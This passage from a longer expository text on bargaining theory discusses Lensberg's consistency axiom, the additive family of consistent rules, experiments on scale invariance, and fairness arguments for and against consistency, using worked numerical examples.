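| Efficiency, consistency, Thomson's weaker continuity | At least three | Nash only |
| Individual optimality, consistency | Unlimited | Nash only |
| Consistency | Unlimited | Nash and the disagreement rule |
| Strict individual rationality, consistency | Unlimited | Nash only |

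## Other consistent rules and how to choose among them

Every row of that table assumes anonymity and scale invariance. Without them many more rules are consistent, and Lensberg's 1987 theorem describes all those that are also efficient and continuous. If there are at least three potential parties, a rule $F$ is efficient, continuous and pairwise consistent if and only if there is a function $f_i$ for each party such that, for every group $P$ and every problem $S$,

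$$F(S)=\arg\max_{x\in S}\ \sum_{i\in P} f_i(x_i).$$

Each $f_i$ must be continuous and strictly increasing, and may equal minus infinity at zero. The sums must also be strictly quasi-concave, so that only one point in a convex set has the largest sum. The Nash solution belongs to this family with $f_i(x_i)=\log x_i$, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

Another member uses $f_i(x_i)=\sqrt{x_i}$. In the resource problem $x_1+x_2+2x_3\le 6$, a unit of gain for party 3 takes twice as much of the resource as a unit for anyone else. At the maximum, the slope of the square root must therefore be twice as large for party 3, which happens when $x_3$ is a quarter of $x_1$. The gains are $(2.4,\,2.4,\,0.6)$. If party 3 leaves with 0.6, the other two share the remaining 4.8 units and get 2.4 each. If party 2 leaves with 2.4, parties 1 and 3 face $x_1+2x_3\le 3.6$ and again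 get 2.4 and 0.6.

Like the Nash solution, all rules of this kind are consistent because the departed parties contribute only a constant. It is more surprising that no other rules are consistent.

### Why a consistent rule must maximise a sum

The three conditions do not assume that a rule maximises anything. Lensberg relates the result to separability, an older idea in welfare economics. An ordering of social outcomes is separable if people with the same utility in two outcomes do not affect how those outcomes rank. Marcus Fleming proposed this condition in 1952, and Gérard Debreu's work of 1960 implies that a continuous separable ordering ranks outcomes by a sum of separate functions, one for each person. Consistency is the corresponding condition for rules. Separability presupposes an ordering, but Lensberg's theorem derives the ordering from how the rule treats different groups.

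The proof recovers the functions from the rule's choices, much as economists recover a consumer's preferences from purchases. A problem with a flat boundary, $\sum_i p_iy_i\le w$, resembles a consumer's budget, with parties in place of goods and $p_i$ as the price of a unit of gain for party $i$. The rule's choice $x$ corresponds to the bundle the consumer buys.

1. Let everyone except $i$ and $j$ leave. The two who remain face a flat problem with the same prices, and consistency requires that they get $x_i$ and $x_j$. So $p_i/p_j$ must be the price ratio at which these two, bargaining alone, would get $(x_i,x_j)$. Call it $M(x_i,x_j)$. It doesn't depend on anyone else's gain.
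2. Bring in a third party $k$. Since $p_i/p_j$ equals $p_i/p_k$ divided by $p_j/p_k$,

$$M(x_i,x_j)=\frac{M(x_i,x_k)}{M(x_j,x_k)} .$$

3. The left side doesn't involve $x_k$, so we can set $x_k=1$ on the right. The numerator then depends only on $x_i$ and the denominator only on $x_j$. Let $f_i$ be the function whose slope at $x_i$ is $M(x_i,1)$. The slopes of $f_i$ and $f_j$ at $x$ are then in the same ratio as the prices, as they must be where $f_i+f_j$ is largest on a flat boundary.

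Under the Nash solution, every party uses the same amount $p_ix_i$, so $M(x_i,x_j)=x_j/x_i$. Setting $x_j=1$ gives $1/x_i$, the slope of the logarithm. The second step needs a third party, so the theorem fails for a pool of two. The sketch also assumes that only one price ratio leads to each outcome, but Lensberg shows that the exceptions are too few to matter.

### Narrowing the family

Some rules in the family behave strangely. In one of Lensberg's examples, party 1's function is $e^{x_1}$ and party 2's is $\tfrac12\log x_2$. If the two share a resource and each needs one unit of it per unit of gain, party 2 gets all of it when there is half a unit or less. With one unit, party 1 gains about 0.77 and party 2 about 0.23. With three units, party 1 gains about 2.97 and party 2 about 0.03, so party 2 loses as the resource grows, and party 1's share approaches 100%. The rule is nevertheless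 efficient, continuous and consistent.

Symmetry rules this out by making all the functions $f_i$ identical. Homogeneity rules it out in another way. It requires that multiplying every party's gains by the same factor multiply the outcome by that factor. Price ratios don't change when everyone's gains grow together, so the ratio of the slopes $f_i'(x_i)/f_j'(x_j)$ must not change either. Only power functions and logarithms have slopes that behave like this:

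$$f_i(x_i)=\frac{\alpha_i}{r}\,x_i^{\,r}\ \ (r<1,\ r\neq 0)\qquad\text{or}\qquad f_i(x_i)=\alpha_i\log x_i .$$

The exponent $r$ is the same for everyone, but the positive weights $\alpha_i$ may differ unless symmetry makes them equal. The family stops short of $r=1$, the plain sum of gains, because more than one outcome can maximize that sum. In the resource problem, every division of the six units between parties 1 and 2 gives a sum of 6.

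Scale invariance also covers a change in one party's unit alone. Suppose an analyst measures party 3's utility in units a quarter the size, so that its numbers are four times as large. Under the square-root rule, party 3's term doubles from $\sqrt{x_3}$ to $\sqrt{4x_3}=2\sqrt{x_3}$. Party 3's gain rises from 0.6 to 1.5 in the old units, although no preference has changed. With logarithms, the same change only adds a constant, since $\log(4x_3)=\log 4+\log x_3$. No other function in the family has this property, so scale invariance leaves only the logarithm.

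The next table shows the gains under each symmetric rule in the resource problem, in the original units. The last row is the leximin rule, which these rules approach as $r$ goes to $-\infty$.

| Rule | Gains | Gains if party 3's unit is a quarter the size |
|---|---|---|
| Square roots ($r=\tfrac12$) | (2.4, 2.4, 0.6) | (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) |
| Logarithms (Nash) | (2, 2, 1) | (2, 2, 1) |
| Negative reciprocals ($r=-1$) | (1.76, 1.76, 1.24) | (2.22, 2.22, 0.78) |
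| Leximin | (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | (2.4, 2.4, 0.6) |

If the exponent is positive, a party benefits from having its utility expressed in larger numbers. If the exponent is negative, the party loses, because it looks better off and the rule favours those with less. Anyone who uses one of these rules other than Nash's must therefore be able to justify the units of utility.

If the units are justified, one way to choose the exponent is to ask how much less a party should gain when each unit of its gain takes twice as many resources as another party's. The Nash solution gives that party half as much as the other, the square-root rule a quarter as much, and leximin the same amount.

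If scale invariance holds but symmetry doesn't, the result is a weighted Nash solution, which maximises $\prod_i x_i^{\alpha_i}$. In the resource problem, weights of 2, 1 and 1 give party 1 half of the resource and the others a quarter each, so the gains are $(3,\,1.5,\,0.75)$. Each party's weight must be the same in every group, so if party 1 counts twice as much as party 2 when they bargain with party 3, it also counts twice as much when they bargain alone. The remaining conditions don't determine the weights, so the choice of weights needs a separate justification. Driesen (2016), in *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions*, notes that unequal treatment can arise naturally in actual negotiations if the procedure treats the parties differently.

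### Experiments on scale invariance

The choice between the Nash solution and the other symmetric rules depends on scale invariance, so it matters how people bargain when the scales differ. Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen ran an early test in 1974, which *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes in detail. Thirty pairs of undergraduates bargained face to face, ten pairs in each of three conditions, and everyone knew all the payoffs.

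The first ten pairs divided a dollar, and all split it equally. The next ten also divided a dollar, but one person could receive at most 60 cents. They all split it equally too, as contraction independence predicts. The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, each worth one cent to one person and two cents to the other. If money measures utility, any efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant rule gives each person 30 chips, worth 30 and 60 cents. All ten pairs agreed to give 40 chips to the first person and 20 to the second, so each received 40 cents.

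This experiment's weak point is its assumption that utility is proportional to money. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf avoided it in 1979 by having people bargain over lottery tickets. A player with 40 per cent of the tickets had a 40 per cent chance of winning a personal prize and otherwise won nothing. If winning has utility 1 and not winning has utility 0, an expected-utility maximiser's utility is the probability of winning, whatever the player's attitude to risk. A larger prize changes only the unit of utility, so a scale-invariant rule gives the same division of tickets for any prizes.

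The players bargained anonymously through computer terminals, and each played four games against different opponents. In eleven pairs both players knew both prizes, and in eight pairs each player knew only their own. The table gives player 1's percentage of the tickets minus player 2's, averaged over the pairs.

| Prizes for players 1 and 2 | Most that player 2 could receive | Both prizes known | Only own prize known |
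|---|---|---|---|
| \$1 and \$1 | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| \$1 and \$1 | 60% | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| \$1.25 and \$3.75 | 100% | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| \$1.25 and \$3.75 | 60% | 21.6 | 2.5 |

The Nash solution predicts a difference of zero in every cell. Equal expected winnings would require a difference of 50 points in the last two rows. Players who knew both prizes ended up between these two values, and when there was no limit, the player with the smaller prize got roughly 67 per cent of the tickets. Players who knew only their own prize divided the tickets almost equally.

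These equal divisions are consistent with scale invariance when people can't compare prizes, but Roth and Malouf point out that the players may simply have divided equally whatever they were bargaining over. Their 1982 experiment tested this possibility and found systematic violations of scale invariance even when players had only partial information.

*Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reviews two further experiments. In the first, Roth, Malouf and Keith Murnighan stated the prizes in chips with a cash value. Players who knew how many chips the opponent could win, but not what the chips were worth, still divided the tickets about equally. Knowing the cash values shifted the agreements, so the players compared money rather than just any number attached to the prize. The second experiment, reported in *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Murnighan,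 1982), used prizes of \$20 and \$5 and varied what each player knew. The shift depended mainly on whether the player with the \$5 prize knew both prizes.

Roth and Schoumaker then manipulated what bargainers expected of each other. Bargainers with different expectations obtained different payoffs, even though the feasible utilities and the disagreement point were the same. This is a problem for any bargaining rule meant to describe behaviour, because a rule assigns only one outcome to each feasible set.

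Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, report that their data also reject scale invariance, but support efficiency, symmetry, contraction independence and monotonicity. In a significant fraction of agreements, participants divided the money equally in highly unequal circumstances, even when this violated individual rationality, the condition that nobody accept less than their disagreement payoff.

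So the most disputed of Nash's conditions holds up better in experiments than one that theorists usually accept. These experiments all involved two parties, so they do not test consistency, and an arbitrator need not imitate what people do. But they show that people use a common measure of their gains when they have one. If the parties accept money as that measure, a power rule or leximin applied to money may seem fairer to them than the Nash solution. Without a common measure, nothing justifies the units that those rules need.

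### Monotonicity in place of scale invariance

The leximin rule is what remains if individual monotonicity replaces scale invariance in Lensberg's main theorem. The Nash solution isn't monotonic in this sense. Take the problem

$$x_1+x_2\le 2,\qquad x_1\le 1,$$

where the Nash solution is $(1,1)$. Now expand it to

$$5x_1+x_2\le 6,\qquad x_2\le 2 .$$

Party 2's best possible gain is still 2. For every gain of party 2, party 1 can now have at least as much as before, and usually more. Yet the Nash solution moves from $(1,1)$ to $(0.8,\,2)$, so party 1 loses from an expansion in its own favour. This happens because party 2's gain can now double while party 1's falls by only a fifth, which raises the product of their gains. Leximin picks $(1,1)$ in both problems because it never lowers the smallest gain to raise a larger one.

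But leximin is discontinuous, which is why it isn't a member of the additive family. On the box where it passed the consistency test, leximin picks $(1,2,3)$. If the slight trade-off $x_1+0.01(x_2+x_3)\le 1.02$ replaces party 1's limit, it picks $(1,1,1)$, so parties 2 and 3 lose half and two thirds of their gains. The Nash solution gives $(0.97,\,2,\,3)$. The two rules differ in how they weigh a three per cent loss for one party against much larger gains for the others. Someone who finds leximin too rigid but wants to favour those with less can use a power rule with a negative exponent, which is continuous but violates individual monotonicity.

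### Does consistency avoid contraction independence?

Lensberg presents the main theorem as evidence that the Nash solution depends less on contraction independence than people often think. The 1987 theorem complicates this claim, because it shows that efficiency, continuity and pairwise consistency together imply contraction independence, even without anonymity or scale invariance. Any rule that satisfies those three axioms belongs to the additive family, and every rule in that family satisfies contraction independence, since a point that maximises a sum over a set also maximises it over any subset that contains the point.

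Lensberg proves contraction independence first and uses it to derive the additive form. The basic argument from the previous section, in which $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, works for any problem $S$ and any smaller problem $S'$ inside it that has the same boundary near $F(S)$. In the construction, parties 1 and 2 face $S'$ when party 3 takes its full gain of 1, and the set they face grows to $S$ as party 3's gain falls slightly below 1. As the range of gains over which the set grows gets narrower, the same steps as before give $F(S')=F(S)$. Continuity extends the result to smaller problems whose boundary differs from that of $S$ near $F(S)$.

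Continuity is essential here. Lensberg describes an efficient and consistent rule that violates contraction independence. For parties 1 and 2, it selects the efficient point with the lowest minimum gain, breaking ties by the lowest maximum gain and then by the lower gain for party 1. On the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, it selects $(0,2)$. If the corner $(2,0)$ moves in to $(1,0)$, the point $(0,2)$ is still available, but the rule selects $(1,0)$, which is now efficient. The rule is unappealing, but it shows that consistency and contraction independence are different conditions.

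Replacing contraction independence with consistency answers some objections but not others. Critics who reject the reasoning behind contraction independence, which treats a group in conflict like a single rational chooser, can accept Lensberg's argument because consistency has a different justification. The replacement doesn't help critics who reject what contraction independence implies, because Lensberg's axioms together imply the same thing.

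Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa made an objection of the second kind in 1957. Suppose two parties face $x_1+x_2\le 1$ and agree on $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. If a new limit $x_2\le\tfrac12$ removes every outcome better for party 2, contraction independence keeps the agreement unchanged. Party 2 then gets its largest possible gain, while party 1 gets only half of its own. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would move the agreement to $(\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$. Thomson asked in 1994 why, if the contraction is skewed against one party, "the compromise [should] be prevented from moving against him". Nakada and Nakamura (2025) take this question as typical of the criticism in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*.

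*Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions* (Nakamura, 2025) weakens the condition to address this objection. The weaker condition applies only if all parties have the same best possible gain in the larger problem, and likewise in the smaller one, so it does not cover the new limit on party 2. Together with efficiency, anonymity, scale invariance and continuity, it allows a class of rules for a fixed group, with the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules at opposite extremes.

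These rules divide each gain by the party's best possible gain and then take a weighted product whose weights depend on the outcome. Nakamura describes an arbitrator who consults experts averse to inequality. In the simplest case there is one expert, who judges each outcome by the permitted weights that give it the lowest value. If only equal weights are permitted, the result is the Nash solution. If all weights are permitted, the expert puts all the weight on the party with the smallest fraction of its best possible gain, and the result is the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Weights between 0.4 and 0.6 give $(0.6,\,0.4)$ in Luce and Raiffa's smaller problem, which lies between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes. Lensberg's theorem implies that, on convex problems, the Nash solution is the only one of these rules that can be pairwise consistent for groups of every size while picking a single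 outcome in every problem.

Nakada and Nakamura weaken a different part of the condition. They allow a rule to select several outcomes, which splits contraction independence into two requirements. First, an outcome chosen in a larger problem must also be chosen in a smaller one if it is still available. Second, if any outcome chosen in the smaller problem is also chosen in the larger one, then every outcome chosen in the smaller problem must also be chosen in the larger one.

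Suppose a rule selects both an equal outcome and an unequal one with a higher total. If a new option makes everyone better off than the equal outcome does, it seems reasonable for the rule to select the new option instead of the equal outcome and keep the unequal one, but the second half forbids this.

Relaxing the second half leads to rules that always include the choices of some weighted Nash solution. For instance, a panel might agree only that party 1's weight should be between one third and two thirds. If two parties divide six units, the panel would accept every division from $(2,4)$ to $(4,2)$. Such rules are useful for someone who is unsure about the weights, but they don't answer Luce and Raiffa, who object to the first half.

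### Redefining the reduced problem

Those who share Luce and Raiffa's view can instead change the consistency test so that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule passes. The rule failed the original test because a slice can reduce the remaining parties' best possible gains in unequal proportions.

Driesen's conditional consistency keeps the slice but applies the test to a pair only if their best possible gains shrink in the same proportion. In the earlier example with $x_1+x_2+2x_3\le 6$ and $x_1\le 3$, this happens only when party 1 leaves, which is the one case the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule passed, so its two failures no longer count. Driesen argues that when the proportions change, we can infer little from a party's bargaining position in the slice about what it could demand in the full problem.

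Driesen states that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies conditional consistency, but this needs a qualification with four or more parties. Suppose $x_1+x_2\le 1$, $x_3\le 1$ and $x_4\le 1$. Everyone's best possible gain is 1, and the rule gives everyone one half. If parties 1 and 2 leave, the best possible gains of the other two are still 1, so conditional consistency applies, but the rule now gives them 1 each instead of one half. This happens because the original outcome was inefficient. Driesen's theorem concerns lexicographic versions of the rule, which avoid this inefficiency by continuing to raise any gains that can still increase, as leximin does. Conditional consistency and several standard conditions characterise this family, which includes weighted versions because Driesen doesn't assume anonymity.

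Hans Peters, Stef Tijs and José Zarzuelo defined the reduced problem differently in 1994. They project the feasible set onto the two remaining parties and shrink the projection by the same factor for both until the agreed gains lie on its boundary. This preserves the ratio of the parties' best possible gains, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule always satisfies this version of consistency.

In the resource example, its agreement was $(1.2,\,2.4,\,1.2)$. If party 3 leaves, the projection is $x_1+x_2\le 6$ with $x_1\le 3$, and shrinking it by the factor 0.6 gives

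$$x_1+x_2\le 3.6,\qquad x_1\le 1.8 .$$

The rule picks $(1.2,2.4)$, as agreed. But the altered problem no longer describes what parties 1 and 2 can do, because it excludes $(3,\,0.6)$, which they could reach while party 3 keeps its 1.2.

In other cases, the altered problem includes impossible agreements. Driesen takes the three-party problem $x_1+x_3\le 1$, $x_2\le 1$, where the Nash solution is $(\tfrac12,1,\tfrac12)$. After party 3 leaves, the altered problem for the other two is the unit square. The Nash solution then gives each of them 1, so it fails the test, even though party 1 can't get 1 while party 3 keeps its half.

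The altered test can also miss waste. Driesen considers a rule that uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for one or two parties and half of it for larger groups. Three parties dividing six units would get 2 each under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so this rule gives them 1 each and leaves three units unused. When one party leaves, the altered test shrinks the projection until the other two have only 2 units to divide, so they still get 1 each. Lensberg's test detects the waste because it uses the slice, where the departed party takes only its own unit and the other two have 5 to divide.

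Driesen's case for the conditional test assumes that the model represents actual negotiations and that best possible gains matter in them. The experiments with a 60 per cent limit offer some evidence on the second assumption. With equal prizes, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule predicts that the limit should give player 1 an advantage of 25 percentage points. The average advantage was 1.9 points when players knew both prizes, and −1.3 when they didn't. With unequal prizes known to both, agreements were more favourable to player 2, whom the limit restricted, than they were without the limit. These limits were all above an equal share, however, and a limit that makes equal division impossible might affect bargaining much more.

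## Reasons for and against requiring consistency

Driesen's doubts about the slice concern real negotiations, but consistency can also be a requirement for arbiters, public agencies or principles of fairness. Lensberg allows for both uses. An objection to one defence of consistency may not apply to the others.

### Renegotiation

Harsanyi defends consistency by appealing to self-interest. When three parties have a tentative agreement, holding party 3's payoff fixed leaves a two-party problem between parties 1 and 2. Party 1 will hold out if the usual solution to that problem would give it more than the agreement does, and it can point out that everyone knows how two-party problems end. Lensberg adds that party 2's response doesn't matter, because party 1 can veto the agreement and so prevent it from being the outcome.

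The argument holds party 3's gain constant while parties 1 and 2 quarrel, but it isn't obvious why that gain would stay constant. If no one has signed an agreement, party 3's gain is as provisional as the others'. A quarrel between parties 1 and 2 could prevent any agreement and leave all three with zero. To prevent this, party 3 might give up a little, and party 1 might do better by seeking concessions from both of the others at once.

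Suppose instead that all three parties have signed an enforceable contract and party 3 has collected its share. Party 3's gain is now secure, but party 1 has lost its threat to refuse to cooperate, because party 2 can go to court and get what the contract promised. Under these conditions any agreement survives, whichever rule produced it.

Harsanyi's threat therefore works only in a situation between these two, in which party 3 is safe but the others can still make their part of the deal fail, leaving them both with zero. Bargaining games with exit and Lensberg's story about a house both include such a situation.

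### Arbitration

In Lensberg's story, a bricklayer, a carpenter and a painter all accept an arbiter's division of the money. After the bricklayer has taken his pay and left, the carpenter refuses to start work unless he gets more of what remains. Lensberg remarks that the painter may be surprised to find the arbiter supporting the carpenter, which can only happen if the arbiter's rule is inconsistent.

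An arbiter who uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can end up in this position. Suppose the house pays \$90,000, a regulation caps the carpenter's pay at \$45,000, and each man's gain is his pay. The best possible gains are \$90,000, \$45,000 and \$90,000, so the rule gives the bricklayer \$36,000, the carpenter \$18,000 and the painter \$36,000. After the bricklayer takes his share and leaves, \$54,000 remains. The carpenter's best possible gain is still \$45,000, but the painter's has fallen to \$54,000. The rule now gives the carpenter about \$24,500 and the painter about \$29,500.

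So the carpenter earns an extra \$6,500 by stopping work, with the arbiter's approval. The painter ends up with less than the bricklayer, although the only difference between them is that the bricklayer was paid first. Under such an arbiter, the men have a reason to fight over the order of work. The Nash solution gives each man \$30,000, and it still divides the remaining \$60,000 equally after the bricklayer leaves.

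An arbiter could get the same protection by refusing to reopen signed contracts, and an inconsistent rule would then do no harm. Consistency matters more when the arbiter can't enforce that refusal, for instance because the carpenter can take the dispute over the remaining money to a second arbiter who follows the same rule. Even with a consistent rule, the carpenter can still delay the house, but he can't cite the arbiter's own principles in support.

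### Fairness in separate public agencies

Lensberg also applies consistency to a society in which electricity companies, universities, airlines and broadcasters each serve part of the population. The government tells each organization to treat its own clients fairly. If the allocation that is fair for society as a whole looks unfair to an organization considering only its own clients, that organization will change it, so the fair allocation could never last.

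Suppose an electricity company serves persons 1 and 2, and a university serves persons 2 and 3. Each institution has six units of benefit to distribute, and each person's utility is the total they receive. The Nash solution gives everyone 4, with person 2 receiving 2 from each institution. The electricity company can check this by holding person 3 at 4. This leaves 8 units for persons 1 and 2, and the Nash solution again gives them 4 each.

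But the company gets this answer only if it counts what person 2 receives from the university. If each institution counted only the benefits it hands out, each would divide its six units equally, and the totals would be 3, 6 and 3. So an institution that considers only its own clients must still know how well off they are overall.

Because consistent rules have an additive form, Lensberg advises a government to give every unit the same kind of standard-of-living index for each person and have each unit choose the projects that most increase the sum of its clients' indices. This is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and most of the difficulty is in constructing the indices.

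Lensberg claims only that consistency is necessary for this kind of decentralisation to work. Consistency doesn't guarantee that the separate decisions will lead to the fair allocation. In the earlier example of the workshop and its neighbours, every pair can be content with an agreement that is wrong for the three together.

### Must every part of a fair division be fair?

Michel Balinski and Peyton Young defended consistency as a principle of fairness in their 1982 work on apportioning parliamentary seats. They held that every part of a fair division should itself be fair, and they called their version of the condition uniformity. Lensberg cites them when he argues that an agreement should not count as a fair compromise for a group if it is unfair for some of its members.

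The method of largest remainders is an example of what the consistency requirement was meant to exclude. Suppose regions A, B and C have 140,000, 635,000 and 225,000 inhabitants and share ten seats. Exact proportionality would give them 1.4, 6.35 and 2.25 seats. The method first gives them the whole numbers 1, 6 and 2. The last seat goes to A, which has the largest fraction left over, so the result is 2, 6 and 2.

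If C keeps its two seats and the method is applied to the eight that A and B hold, their exact shares are about 1.45 and 6.55. B now gets the last seat, so A has one seat and B has seven. The inhabitants of B can complain that the same method would give them another seat if it were applied to the two regions alone.

Thomson rejects this as a fairness argument for consistency in *On the Axiomatics of Resource Allocation*, published in 2012. There are good grounds for doubt. For one thing, a rule can be consistent and grossly unfair. Rank the parties by number, give party 1 the most it can get, then give party 2 the most it can get from what is left, and so on. In the problem

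$$x_1+x_2+2x_3\le 6,\qquad x_1\le 3,$$

this rule gives $(3,3,0)$. If party 1 leaves with 3, party 2 takes the remaining three units of the resource, as before. If party 2 leaves with 3, party 1 takes the remaining three. If party 3 leaves with nothing, the other two still get 3 each. The rule passes every test because it favours the same people in every group.

Consistency requires a rule's decisions to agree with each other, but not to meet any independent standard of fairness. In Lensberg's theorem, a separate condition, anonymity, excludes rules that rank people by name. Anyone who defends the Nash solution as fair has to rely on anonymity as well as consistency.

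The principle also assumes that one can judge part of a division without looking at the rest. A supporter of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule will deny this, because under that rule the carpenter's fair pay depends on the most he could have earned when all \$90,000 was available, and the later problem omits that information. On this view, the original division is still fair, and the arbiter's mistake was to rule again with less information. The reply that every part of a fair division must be fair doesn't answer this objection, because it assumes that the missing information is irrelevant.

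### Solidarity among those who remain

Thomson's 2012 paper gives a different fairness argument, in which consistency follows from solidarity together with some efficiency. Solidarity means that when some parties leave, those who remain should all gain or all lose, or at least none should gain while another loses. None of them caused the departure, so it shouldn't benefit some of them at the others' expense.

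Suppose the parties agree on $x$, some of them leave with their shares, and the rule then gives the remaining parties $y$. Solidarity requires that either $y_i\ge x_i$ for all of the remaining parties or $y_i\le x_i$ for all of them.

- If nobody loses and somebody gains, the original agreement was inefficient, because the remaining parties could have had $y$ while the departed ones kept their shares.
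- If nobody gains and somebody loses, the new outcome is inefficient, because the remaining parties could still have what they had under $x$.

If the rule is efficient both before and after the departure, $y$ must therefore equal $x_P$, and the rule is consistent.

This gives supporters of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule more to explain. The bricklayer took exactly his agreed pay and the other two could still have had theirs, yet his departure transfers \$6,500 from the painter to the carpenter. Supporters can reply that the painter's prospects shrank and the carpenter's did not, but they must then defend the transfer. Satisfying solidarity doesn't make a rule fair, however. The rule that ranks people by number also satisfies it, since nobody's gain changes when others leave with their shares.

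The argument concerns parties who leave with the shares the rule has given them. If a party instead leaves with nothing, it gives up its claim and the others can divide everything. Solidarity then requires that none of the remaining parties lose, which is Thomson's 1983 condition on newcomers in reverse.

A rule can respect solidarity in one case and violate it in the other. Return to the workshop (party 3) and its two neighbours, but drop the separate limit on the workshop's gain:

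$$2x_1+x_3\le 3,\qquad 2x_2+x_3\le 3 .$$

The last two columns show what neighbour 1 and the workshop get after neighbour 2 leaves.

| Rule | Agreement for all three | Neighbour 2 leaves with its gain | Neighbour 2 leaves with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.75, 1.5) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (0.75, 0.75, 1.5) | (1, 1) | (0.75, 1.5) |
| Egalitarian | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

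Under the Nash solution, the workshop and neighbour 1 keep the same gains if neighbour 2 leaves with its gain. If neighbour 2 leaves with nothing, the workshop gains and neighbour 1 loses, because more noise now reduces only one neighbour's gain instead of two, and the product of the gains is therefore largest at a higher level of noise. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the other two keep the same gains if neighbour 2 leaves with nothing, but some of the workshop's gain shifts to neighbour 1 if neighbour 2 leaves with its gain.

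In this example, the egalitarian rule respects solidarity both when people leave with their shares and when they leave without them, but it has to compare the parties' utilities. When the pool of parties is unlimited, no efficient, anonymous and scale-invariant rule respects solidarity in both cases in every problem. By Lensberg's theorem, only the Nash solution could, and it violates solidarity when neighbour 2 leaves empty-handed. Anyone who defends the Nash solution by appealing to solidarity must therefore explain why solidarity matters only when people leave with their shares.

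Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2010), in *A common ground for resource and welfare egalitarianism*, study how to divide wealth among people who differ in their ability to turn it into an outcome such as a longer life. They assume that these outcomes are comparable between people. They require solidarity whenever the number of people changes, whether or not the available wealth changes too. They note that this axiom is equivalent to consistency together with resource monotonicity, which requires everyone to share in any increase or decrease in wealth.

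The equivalence follows from two cases. When people leave with their shares, the others have the same total to divide as before. If their shares must all move in the same direction, none can change, so the rule is consistent. When people leave empty-handed, the others are in the same position as if those people had taken their shares and then handed them back. Consistency implies that the others' shares don't change when people leave with their shares, and resource monotonicity implies that none of the others loses when those shares are handed back.

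Yet Moreno-Ternero and Roemer describe consistency as "mostly an operational (rather than ethical) axiom". They see it as a kind of stability, because if a subgroup secedes with the wealth assigned to it and applies a consistent rule again, its members divide that wealth as before. The rule that ranks people by number partly supports this description, since a condition that this rule satisfies can't have much ethical content by itself. But consistency is also half of the solidarity axiom that Moreno-Ternero and Roemer present as an appealing principle of justice. Thomson also disputes the usual operational readings of consistency, though he accepts that the word "operational" fits in one sense.

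Secession also fits their model better than it fits bargaining, because a group that secedes with its wealth still has something to divide, while a group that breaks away in pure bargaining has nothing.

### Departures that affect the others

In the table, when neighbour 2 leaves with its gain of 1, the workshop can't gain more than 1 either, because any more noise would push neighbour 2 below its guaranteed gain. The slice therefore describes someone who still lives next door and whose welfare the others have to protect.

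If neighbour 2 took compensation worth 1 and moved to another town, the noise would no longer affect it. The workshop and neighbour 1 would then face only $2x_1+x_3\le 3$, for which the Nash solution is $(0.75,1.5)$. Insisting on the old agreement would be odd when the reason for limiting the noise has gone. Departures can also harm those who remain, for example when a business loses the partner who brings in the customers. In both cases, holding the departed party's utility constant does not describe how its departure changes the others' options.

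Thomson replies that no one actually leaves, and we only imagine some of the parties leaving with their shares. Consistency requires that when the rule is applied to the other parties, with the utilities of those who "left" held fixed, it gives the others the same utilities as before. Externalities then cause no difficulty, because the original feasible set already includes the effect of every agreement on everyone.

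This reply works well for the arguments from solidarity and from decentralised decisions, which need only a comparison between two applications of the rule. It works less well for the argument from arbitration, because there the bricklayer actually leaves and the painter complains about what happens afterwards.

### Fallbacks and the power of subgroups

The reduced problem also needs a disagreement point. The theory reuses the old one, so the remaining parties keep their disagreement payoffs from the full problem. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, includes these payoffs explicitly in the consistency condition.

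In the example of the two institutions, the slice for persons 1 and 2 therefore has a disagreement point of zero. But if the electricity company's clients fail to agree, person 2 still has 2 units from the university. With that fallback, the Nash solution maximises $x_1(x_2-2)$ subject to $x_1+x_2\le 8$, which gives $(3,5)$ instead of $(4,4)$.

Zero can be a defensible reference point for a principle of fair division, because society measures everyone's gains from it and it need not be a credible threat. Harsanyi's argument is harder to defend this way, because the parties are supposed to be thinking about what will actually happen if they don't agree.

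Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, distinguish two kinds of fallback. A disagreement payoff is what a party gets while no group has formed, and the Nash product subtracts it from the party's utility. A threat is what a party or group can secure on its own. It serves only as a constraint, and has no effect unless the agreement would otherwise give that party or group less than the threat.

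If person 2's two units were a threat in this sense, the solution would remain $(4,4)$, because 4 is more than 2. But person 2 would presumably keep receiving the university's benefits during a deadlock over electricity, without having to walk away, so the two units are a disagreement payoff and the objection still holds.

Threats by whole groups cause more trouble. Suppose three parties can share six units, but parties 1 and 2 could make five without party 3, and no other subgroup can make anything. Parties 1 and 2 can then object to the equal division $(2,2,2)$ by threatening to leave and take 2.5 each. Ray and Vohra maximise the product of gains over agreements that no group can block, where a group blocks an agreement if its threat gives every member more. Giving one member of the pair 2.5 is enough to prevent blocking here, since that member then gains nothing by leaving. The two solutions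 are $(2.5,\,1.75,\,1.75)$ and $(1.75,\,2.5,\,1.75)$.

This agreement fails Lensberg's test. If party 3 leaves with 1.75, the others have 4.25 to divide, and the Nash solution gives them 2.125 each instead of the agreed 2.5 and 1.75. The slice covers what parties 1 and 2 can get while party 3 keeps its share, but not what they could have got without party 3, so Lensberg's condition suits only pure bargaining.

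Ray and Vohra also link groups of different sizes, through a condition they call internal consistency. A group's threat must be the result of its members bargaining in the same way as the full group, subject to the threats of their own subgroups. This condition concerns what a group can do alone, whereas Lensberg's concerns what is left after others have their shares.

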